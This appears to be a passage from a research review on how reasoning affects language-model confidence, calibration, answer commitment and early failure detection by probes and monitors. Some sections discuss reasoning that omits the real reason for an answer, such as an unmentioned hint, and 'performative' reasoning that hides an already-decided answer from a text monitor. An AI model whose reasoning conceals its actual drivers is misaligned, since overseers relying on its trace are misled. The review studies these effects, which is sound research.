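Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B with thinking turned on) and added two harder tests, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The models saw their traces again when they stated their confidence and when they decided whether to commit. Even with the traces available, stated confidence still predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 cases, with a median gap of 0.16.

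However, token probability lost its clear advantage. Stated confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in four of the seven cases where token probability was available. Final-answer probabilities were often so close to 1 that Kumaran usually measured token probability at a forced answer 95 per cent of the way through the trace. Measuring before the end can miss the reasoning that decides the answer. On SuperGPQA, the models often hadn't settled on an option by that point, and the AUROC was about 0.52, compared with 0.58 once the trace was complete.

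Stated confidence predicted decisions better than correctness, as the gap shows, but it was still informative about correctness. Across all eight models, its AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77.

### The state just after the answer

For Gemma 4, Kumaran also trained linear probes on the hidden state at the token immediately after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt that let it abstain. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.01). Along the decision direction, the answers formed two distinct clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7 per cent of the answers, close to the 15.3 per cent on which the model later abstained.

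A large difference between the two AUROCs is partly to be expected. The model's decision has to come from its internal states, but correctness depends on facts the model may never have learned, which no probe can recover. The independence of the two directions is stronger evidence that the model doesn't decide purely by estimating correctness, because if it did, the directions should overlap considerably.

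At the last token of the question, the probes reached only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the decision signal emerges largely after the model has answered. But the options come after that token, so between the two measurements the model both reads the options and receives an answer. A probe at the end of the options would separate the effect of reading them from the effect of receiving an answer.

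Kumaran took the direction in Gemma 4's hidden states that distinguishes high from low stated confidence, removed the part it shares with token probability, and pushed the states along what remained. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, which is causal evidence that this direction affects abstention. The corresponding direction for token probability also had an effect, so abstention seems to depend on both.

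### The same answer from the model and from a user

If a model is more confident in an answer only because the answer is presented as its own, the extra confidence can't come from evidence about the question. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested for this effect on MMLU with six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They placed a candidate answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right.

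Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 0.16 with P(True), 0.18 with a stated percentage and 0.27 with a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with increases of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22. A tendency to agree with users would have produced the opposite result.

The experiment differs from ordinary commitment because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put all four options in the model's turn, one at a time, so most of the model's "own" answers were ones it would not have chosen. The results show that attribution alone can raise confidence, but not how much more confidence a model gains by producing an answer itself. The prompts also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. The effect also appeared on tests without fixed options, including GSM8K, where the average increase was between 0.10 and 0.20.

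Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend it as a simple remedy. On the multiple-choice questions, almost any change that lowered confidence would have helped. Only one option in four is right, so confidence across the four options should average 0.25. It averaged between about 0.50 and 0.79 in the model's turn, depending on the measure, and between 0.34 and 0.61 in the user's. The study doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether moving an answer to the user's turn helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't help if it lowers confidence in both equally.

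### What more reasoning does to calibration

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied how much reasoning Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did before giving an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Averaged over five data sets, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 per cent and lowered ECE by 5.5 per cent. On SimpleQA, however, more reasoning raised accuracy slightly and ECE by much more, so calibration got worse. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and longer reasoning seldom supplies a fact the model hasn't learned, which is also the problem with the Alder Bridge.

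They then looked only at questions a model got wrong at every level of effort. ECE on these rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE is the average stated confidence, so both models became surer of their wrong answers. We would expect this if the models were becoming committed to their answers, but Mei and colleagues don't give the corresponding rise for questions the models always got right. If confidence in those rose by more, evidence would explain the pattern better.

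The average improvement is also ambiguous. If a model always states 95 per cent confidence, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.25 when its accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent, although users learn nothing new from its stated confidence. The four models that Mei and colleagues compared across data sets behaved somewhat like this. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude, which adjusted its confidence best.

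Having a model review a trace in a new session gave mixed results. The prompt attributed the trace to another model, so ownership should have mattered less. But average ECE rose slightly with a neutral request to assess the answer. Asking the model to find flaws lowered average ECE, though Claude became more overconfident. Changing the attribution therefore isn't always enough to improve calibration, at least when the model also sees the original confidence, as it did with the neutral request.

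In the multiple-choice study by Fu and colleagues, reasoning raised the probability of right and wrong answers alike. On subjects such as history and moral disputes, it barely changed accuracy or lowered it, but the models still became much more confident in wrong answers. However, the probability rose more when reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one than when the model was wrong both times. That looks like a response to evidence, although a model that changes its answer was probably less sure to begin with, so its probability had more room to rise.

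*ThinkJev* (2026) reports that raw logits became more overconfident as the reasoning grew longer. Thinking still helped. For Qwen3.5-27B, it corrected 1,971 wrong decisions and made 260 right ones wrong. But one temperature can't calibrate the probabilities at every length of reasoning, so anyone who changes the reasoning budget has to refit it.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) provides the weakest evidence of harm. They wrote 47 trap questions and prompted Llama-3.1-8B to answer with no reasoning, two or three sentences of reasoning, a structured solution, or a full solution with checks. ECE was 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with brief reasoning, 0.050 with a structured solution, and 0.015 with a full solution and checks. They suggest that a few sentences are enough to commit the model to a wrong answer but too few for it to correct the mistake.

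These ECE values can't be right if the other reported figures are. With wₘ as the share of answers in bin m,

Σ wₘ |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ| ≥ |average accuracy − average confidence|,

because taking absolute values bin by bin prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling. With the fullest reasoning, average confidence was about 0.98 and accuracy 0.74, so ECE must be at least 0.24. The reported value is 0.015. The difference between average confidence and accuracy is easier to interpret. It was 0.49 without reasoning and 0.245 with the fullest, so overconfidence halved.

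Only 42 per cent of responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence, and the two researchers acknowledge that uncertain answers may be the ones missing. Their theoretical argument doesn't settle the matter either. It assumes that the model picks a hypothesis at the start and that later reasoning almost never replaces it. This implies that confidence grows while accuracy stays the same, but in the experiment accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.74.

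### Whether confident wording causes confidence

Commitment might also come from the tone of a trace. A model that has written many confident sentences may then give its answer a high probability, whatever those sentences were about.

The tone of a trace is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model rate how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.67 on legal questions, where it was right 76 per cent of the time, and 0.68 on HLE, where it was right 6 per cent of the time. Individual steps can be sound in a solution that fails, but a reader couldn't tell from the tone that it had failed. Training for reasoning didn't bring the wording closer to the models' internal confidence, though this comparison is difficult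 because three ways of estimating internal confidence gave conflicting results on the same traces.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that training models to think made them acknowledge uncertainty more often. These acknowledgements often had either no association or a negative association with correct answers.

To test cause and effect, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, 2026) first looked for phrases that go with high confidence. They collected traces from seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" to each trace, and recorded the probability of the chosen option. They then used a regression to relate this probability to phrases of one to five words. The results were often counterintuitive. In one distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, "answer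 wait let" went with higher confidence and "consider" with lower. Some of the phrases are fragments because the regression ignored very common words.

They then told each model either to avoid or to use the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. If the phrases cause overconfidence, avoiding them should lower ECE and using them should raise it.

| Model | ECE, no instruction | ECE, told to avoid the phrases | ECE, told to use the phrases |
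|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (Qwen) | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 |

Telling models to avoid the phrases lowered ECE in six models and left it unchanged in the seventh. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases have a causal effect, and say that telling models to use them increases overconfidence. But that instruction also lowered ECE in five of the seven models, sometimes by almost as much. When opposite instructions have similar effects, the most likely explanation is something they share, perhaps that any extra instruction makes a model write differently. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 27 to 50 per cent when it was told to avoid the phrases, so the instruction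 changed much more than a few words.

In a further test, Ozaki and colleagues gave no instruction but subtracted a penalty from the logits of the listed phrases while the model wrote. This lowered ECE in several models and mostly preserved accuracy, which is better evidence that the wording matters. However, a model that can't write one phrase writes another, and the reasoning after it may also change. Editing a finished trace avoids this problem because only the chosen words change. Yoon and colleagues removed hedges this way, and Welch and colleagues masked the answer, so their tests better isolate the text's effect on confidence.

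### How reasoning can still improve stated confidence

These results seem to conflict with those of Podolak and Verma and of Yoon and colleagues, who found that stated confidence became more informative after reasoning. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues likewise report in *Thinking Out Loud* that reinforcement learning and training on reasoning traces can improve the calibration of stated confidence. Most of the conflict comes from differences in the metrics used.

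Suppose a model's stated confidence is 70 per cent for every answer before it reasons, and afterwards 95 per cent for right answers and 77 per cent for wrong ones. Its confidence in wrong answers has risen by 7 points, the same kind of harm that Mei and colleagues found. But AUROC has risen from 0.5 to 1, because every right answer now ranks above every wrong one. If factors unrelated to the facts also influence which answers the model keeps, researchers can find better ranking, more confidence in errors and a commitment component in the same model.

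The studies also use different measures. *ThinkJev* and Fu et al. used token probabilities, which can approach 1 after long reasoning even when stated confidence stays low. Kumaran studied models that don't reason, so that work provides little evidence of how reasoning changes either measure.

The studies also compared different amounts of reasoning. Podolak and Verma started from a model forced to answer at once, with no chance to consider alternatives, whereas Mei and colleagues started from a model that already reasoned and asked whether more effort helped. A model may find most of its reasons for doubt in the first few hundred tokens, while thousands more on an obscure date mainly repeat its favoured guess. The task also matters, because extra steps help more with calculations than with obscure facts.

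Current evidence suggests that a late reading reflects both the support for an answer and the model's commitment to it. Commitment is the more serious problem when the reading is the probability of an answer that a long trace has already given. Confidence stated after reasoning often reflects real evidence, but it also partly reflects commitment.

### An experiment that could separate them

An experiment could settle whether a late reading measures correctness or commitment by changing the evidence in a trace and the model's commitment to its answer independently. Multiplication suits this because answers can be checked exactly. Researchers could collect right and wrong traces for the same problems, so that difficulty could not explain the results. They could also hold the final answer fixed while editing the text before it. For 13 × 745, a real check would divide the proposed product by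 13, which gives 745 if the product is 9,685 but does not give a whole number if it is 9,695.

| Edit to the trace | Prediction if confidence reflects evidence | Prediction if confidence reflects commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Add a real check | Rises for right answers, falls for wrong ones | Changes little |
| Repeat the answer without a check | Stays the same | Rises for both |
| Attribute the whole trace to another model | Stays the same | Falls for both |

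The added passages would all need to be the same length, and the wording of the prompts should differ only in the attribution. After each edit, the researchers would record the probability of the answer and the model's stated confidence, then let the model withdraw the answer. Both kinds of effect would probably appear, so the main result would be their relative size. The experiment should also include questions about obscure facts, with a retrieved document in place of the division, because a model that responds well to arithmetic checks may still mistake repetition for evidence when it has nothing to calculate.

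## How early a wrong answer can be detected

If commitment inflates late readings, an earlier reading might detect wrong answers better. Some researchers argue that a model's uncertainty predicts failure best in the first few hundred tokens, and that later tokens obscure the signal. Others find that failure becomes easier to detect as the reasoning goes on.

A trace can contain three distinct events. An answer becomes decodable when an observer could predict it from the text or hidden states so far. It becomes hard to change when almost every continuation ends in it, even if someone intervenes. Its error becomes detectable when a score ranks the run below runs that end correctly. In the bridge trace, 1889 probably becomes decodable and hard to change at its first mention, but the error may never become detectable, because the model has no information that contradicts the date. Many studies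 of early commitment measure whether an answer is decodable or hard to change, which doesn't show that an error could be detected.

### The commitment point

Thoria and colleagues tested whether later tokens help to detect failure. They computed five measures of the next-token distribution at every position:

- the entropy
- the gap between the two highest probabilities
- the negative log probability of the most likely token
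- the number of tokens needed to cover 90 per cent of the probability
- the share of the listed tokens that are at least 90 per cent as probable as the top one

The mean and maximum of each measure gave ten features, which they computed over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens of a trace and over the full trace. For each window, a logistic regression learned to predict failure. They then compared each window with the full trace:

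Δ(T) = PR-AUC(first T tokens) − PR-AUC(full trace).

The commitment point is the window with the highest PR-AUC, if it beats the full trace. Thoria and colleagues call the failure strongly committed if the 95 per cent interval for Δ excludes zero, and weakly committed if the interval includes zero but the early window does better in more than 80 per cent of bootstrap resamples. If the full trace does best, they call the failure persistent uncertainty. In their interpretation, a committed model settles on a wrong path early and its later tokens are noise, while a persistently uncertain model stays uncertain to the end.

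The name "commitment point" is slightly misleading, because the point is specific to a model and data set and doesn't show where any particular trace went wrong. The table gives PR-AUC for four examples, including LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Model and data set | 128 | 256 | 400 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B, LiveCodeBench (strongly committed) | 0.420 | 0.430 | 0.383 | 0.381 | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
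| Qwen3.5-2B, GPQA (weakly committed) | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.498 | 0.521 | 0.432 | 0.452 | 0.438 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 (persistent) | 0.376 | 0.462 | 0.490 | 0.516 | 0.537 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA (persistent) | 0.427 | 0.465 | 0.461 | 0.442 | 0.441 | 0.469 | 0.517 |

Of 23 configurations, covering eight models and four data sets, 14 were committed and 9 persistent. In the committed configurations, the best early window improved PR-AUC over the full trace by a pooled average of 0.013 (95 per cent interval 0.005 to 0.020). This gain is very small, and in 11 of the 14 configurations the interval for the individual gain included zero.

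Even 0.013 is probably too high, because Thoria and colleagues chose the best window for each configuration and then pooled only the configurations where that window showed an advantage. If six windows had no real advantage and their errors were independent, with a standard error of 0.02, the best of them would still appear to have an advantage of about 0.025 on average. The real windows overlap, so the bias is smaller, but it still favours early readings. The same selection undermines one of the paper's significance tests, because all 14 configurations in the committed group were put there for having a positive Δ.

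A monitor has to choose its window before it knows which one will do best. The paper's appendix gives Δ for every window, and these are the unweighted averages over all 23 configurations:

| Tokens read | 128 | 256 | 400 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Δ | −0.030 | −0.013 | +0.003 | +0.004 | −0.008 | −0.004 |

On average, the first 400 or 512 tokens were about as informative as the full trace, which is useful for a monitor that needs to act early. Using too few tokens can make detection worse. For GPT-4o on MATH-500, the first 128 tokens gave a PR-AUC 0.17 below that of the full trace. No fixed window was meaningfully better than the full trace, so these results don't show that later tokens obscure the signal.

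### Removing the text after the answer

A model often keeps writing after it has answered, perhaps to restate or explain the result. This text can affect features computed from the full output, even though it can't have influenced the answer. Since failed runs tend to be longer, a score based on the full output can detect failure partly through the output's length.

Thoria and colleagues removed everything after the answer marker before computing their features. They used Gemma's single-run score to decide which GPQA questions needed 15 runs. When they skipped the 15 runs for 20 per cent of the questions, they missed no failures, but they missed 35 per cent of them if they hadn't first removed the text after the marker.

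Removing this text doesn't correct for differences in length before the answer. The paper reports that trace lengths did not differ systematically between committed and persistent configurations, but the comparison between right and wrong traces within each configuration is more relevant. If the wrong traces are longer, the full trace contains information about length that a 400-token window mostly lacks. Some persistent cases may therefore reflect the growing length of failed traces instead of growing uncertainty.

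### When the final answer becomes decodable

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) or GPT-OSS-120B from part of its trace. The first, an attention probe, used the hidden states of all the tokens so far, with a learned weight for each. The second, forced answering, cut the trace short and took the model's probabilities for the four options. The third, a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash), read only the text and could report that the reasoning model had not yet indicated an answer.

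On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mainly tests recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, well before the monitor. On the harder GPQA questions, all three started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy along the trace differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

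Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if a model keeps writing as though undecided when its answer can already be decoded with high confidence. In one trace, a probe could decode the model's answer about the meaning of "New World Order" with over 90 per cent confidence from the start, but the model went through all four options three times. The monitor lags behind the probe partly because it was designed to wait for the text to indicate an answer, not to work one out, so it would lag on an easy question even if the trace were perfectly honest.

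A decodable answer can still change. On another question, about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe's confidence in the option that would be right in Python 2 rose to about 90 per cent. When the difference between the versions came up at step 38, both the trace and the probe switched to another option. Backtracking and similar turns were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe's confidence was not high throughout, which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty.

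The probe can save computation by stopping a trace once its confidence reaches a set threshold. On MMLU, a 95 per cent threshold kept 97 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's original performance and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum saving of 80 per cent.) On GPQA, an 80 per cent threshold also kept 97 per cent of performance and saved half the tokens. Stopping early works because later reasoning seldom changes the answer, but a wrong answer can be as stable as a correct one.

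Whether an answer counts as decodable depends on the probe. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance. A forum post, *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, reports a similar result for Gemma-3 27B on 500 two-option questions. In traces that averaged 260 tokens, single-token probes trained to predict the correct answer stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last 10. The post concludes that the model mainly computes its answer at the end. But 500 questions may be too few to find a weak signal in a hidden state with about 5,000 dimensions, and a probe that combined tokens might have found one earlier.

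Even when a probe succeeds, it may only be detecting the words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which the model names several candidate answers. They took the hidden state just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, using only traces where the right one had not yet appeared. One probe predicted the next candidate correctly 96.6 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 23.4 per cent. Another predicted the final answer correctly only 22.1 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 18.6 per cent. The final answer became easy to decode only when the model was about to write it, with accuracy rising from 18.2 per cent sixteen tokens before it first appeared in the conclusion to 85.7 per cent one token before.

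In a further experiment with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was instead easier to decode than the next mention. The model, task and probe type all changed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Still, Han and colleagues show that researchers need to rule out that a probe is detecting the next mention before they interpret a decoded answer as a decision.

The next mention can't explain why some answers can be decoded before the trace begins. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) probed five small instruction-tuned models at the last token of the prompt. On most of the two-option tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88. This fits the difference that Boppana and colleagues found between recall and harder problems.

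### Confidence trajectories from forced answers

Forced answers can also show how a model's confidence changes step by step. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, asked models for an answer after every step of the trace and recorded

cᵢ = P(final answer | question, steps 1 to i).

The sequence c₀, c₁, …, c_N is the confidence trajectory. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school reasoning and science. Instruction-tuned models usually had flat trajectories. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, confidence rose, often sharply at the last step. The distilled models' final answer differed from their initial one in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for instruction-tuned models and 24 per cent for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

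The trajectory follows whichever answer the model finally gives, so it will usually end high for wrong answers as well as right ones. A late rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is solving the problem. A monitor also can't compute the trajectory during generation, because the final answer isn't known yet.

A flat trajectory is also hard to interpret, because a model can consider an alternative and return to its first choice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues inserted hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X" and examined cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In some distilled models, confidence in that answer rose along the trace even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The text influenced the answer but omitted one of the reasons for it, so a monitor reading the text would have had no warning.

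Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, hoped to use changes in belief to separate the steps that influence an answer from those that only sound plausible. They cut traces short on a logical problem and asked the model for its confidence. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* objects that a model might recognise that it is being audited and report whatever confidence seems appropriate. Probes avoid this problem but have others.

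Some researchers count an answer as settled only if it remains stable. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studies wrong answers to questions about images and scores every option at the start, at each quarter of the trace and at the end. It dates commitment from the first checkpoint after which the wrong option the model eventually chooses stays in the lead, counting that checkpoint itself. In the pattern it describes, the correct option is slightly ahead before reasoning, but the wrong one takes the lead after a quarter of the trace and keeps it.

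*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar rule to correct answers in arithmetic. Models could often give the correct answer straight from the prompt, but their accuracy fell when they had to answer partway through the reasoning. They usually settled on an answer only near the end, so a correct answer forced at the start doesn't show that the model has settled on it.

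### When the answer becomes hard to change

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) steered a model at different points in a trace to test whether it could still change its answer. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards a chosen outcome. Their vector was the average hidden state in runs that ended in the target answer, minus the average in runs that ended in other answers. They added it at one position and at every token the model generated afterwards. Steering success was the share of continuations that reached the target, minus the share that would have reached it without steering.

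In their main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10 per cent profit, and the question asks for the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. Llama-3.2 3B correctly calculated the cost as 25.00, so the answer should have been a 3 per cent profit. But at token 114 it wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and almost all continuations from that point on ended in a 3 per cent loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before that word but almost never after it. The word "loss" had much the same effect as the first mention of 1889, although it was not an answer.

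Across token positions, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the normal probability of reaching the target answer, both on a log scale. This supports the idea that interventions work best while the model could still reach other answers. However, the steering experiment covered only four examples, chosen because the model was uncertain about them, so it can't show how often a single word rules out the other answers.

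Cox and colleagues' experiment shows that an answer can be decodable and still change. Their probes could predict most answers before the reasoning began, but steering the model in the opposite direction changed the answer in more than half of cases. The models sometimes invented false premises to support the new answer. Steering with random vectors of the same size also changed some answers, though fewer. In a reasoning model, both kinds of steering had little effect.

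Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, defined commitment without a probe. At each token, they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where each probability covers a fixed set of phrases for that answer. Commitment begins at the first token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, equivalent to a probability of about 0.88, and after which it never favours the other answer before the verdict appears. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write a few lines before saying whether a sum was even, or whether one sum was larger than another. On average, it committed 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the task and wording.

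The model also committed to wrong answers before stating them, on average about 19 tokens before the verdict in eight wrong traces. Researchers can identify this point only after the trace is complete, because it depends on the final answer and on whether δ, the model's preference between the two answers, reverses before the verdict. Steering moved δ but didn't reliably change the answer the model wrote, so shifting this preference directly may not be enough to change the verdict.

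Resampling gives another estimate of when a wrong answer can no longer be corrected. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restarted failed mathematics traces from the last valid step before an error. In just over 20 per cent of them, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer. This is consistent with the restart experiments on thinking traps, where most attempts also failed. When restarts fail even from the last valid step, an alarm at the first error would come too late to help.

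### When the error becomes detectable

Errors often happen early relative to the length of the trace. Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, with some human checking, to label each paragraph in traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics. Over 85 per cent of the transitions from a valid step to an invalid one came in the first 30 per cent of the trace.

That figure depends on how long the trace continues after the error, and wrong traces tend to continue for a long time. A mistake at token 900 comes 90 per cent of the way through a trace that stops at token 1,000, but only 15 per cent of the way through one that continues to token 6,000. Researchers would need each error's position in tokens to compare it with the point at which a monitor takes its reading.

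On average, entropy rose sharply at the point of error and stayed higher in later invalid paragraphs. This counts against the idea that later tokens obscure the signal. But Gemini had access to the completed trace when it labelled the errors, whereas a monitor has to decide which spikes matter as they occur, and correct traces can have such spikes too.

Hidden states may predict a wrong answer even earlier. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe at the end of the first step predicted failure in Qwen2.5-3B with an AUROC of 0.787, almost the same as the 0.800 it reached at the end of the trace. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the first-step AUROC was 0.686. The Qwen result comes from only 89 examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.05. A probe this early may also be detecting that the question is hard, as Bulut's early probes apparently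 did. Grünefeld and colleagues' result from the first few hundred tokens of a trace could have a similar explanation.

Knowing that a question is hard helps in deciding which answers to check, but it doesn't show that a particular run has gone wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tested a calibrated correctness probe on wrong traces from an 8-billion-parameter model. Halfway through the trace, the probe missed 81 per cent of the failures in which a single step had made the trace unrecoverable, and 47 per cent of those in which another attempt would have succeeded. Early detection most needs to catch these failures, because the model had a chance of answering correctly. A probe with a different training design, using the same hidden states, missed more of the second kind than the first, so the difference between the two rates is weak evidence about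 the model itself.

The text of a trace sometimes contains early signs that the answer will be wrong. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests how well models find the best explanation for a set of observations. Traces with wrong answers contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, before the model had settled on an explanation. Around the midpoint they also contained more hedging and backtracking. These comparisons use traces from the same data set but don't match them by question, so question difficulty may explain some of the difference here too.

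In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) provide evidence that warnings of a wrong answer come late. The task was to decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, checking or backtracking, and computed a warning score from the sequence of labels. They set the thresholds on half the problems and tested them on the other half.

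| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | None |

For both models in the first two rows, the score rose above chance only near the end of the trace, even though the rows look like early detection. Before that, flags would have been about as common on correct traces as on wrong ones. A monitor that stopped the model at an early flag could therefore lose many correct answers. The weak result for the largest model also suggests a threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

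### A test with the reading point fixed in advance

To settle whether later tokens add information or obscure it, researchers would have to choose where in the trace to measure uncertainty before seeing the test results. They could use one group of models and tasks to choose a window, a set of features and an alarm threshold, then apply them unchanged to new models and tasks. The early window should still beat the full trace if later tokens obscure the signal, and the full trace should win if they add information. Sourav and Balwani's split between problems is a partial version of this test, but they calibrated each model separately and stayed with the same kind of task.

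The comparison should exclude text after the answer, include a length-only baseline, and contrast right and wrong attempts at the same problem, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does.

Researchers could use the same traces to measure when each of the three events happens. At fixed token positions, they could try to decode the eventual answer, sample continuations to see whether it still changes, and test whether a score separates right runs from wrong ones. The share of traces in which the answer becomes fixed long before its error becomes detectable would show how often a monitor would catch an error too late for the model to correct it easily.

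The test would need to be large to detect a difference as small as 0.013. For Gemma on the 198 GPQA questions, the 95 per cent interval for the best window extended about 0.10 on either side of the estimate. Since interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, narrowing it to 0.01 on either side would take about 100 times as many questions, or nearly 20,000. A smaller study could detect losses as large as the 0.17 that GPT-4o showed on MATH-500.
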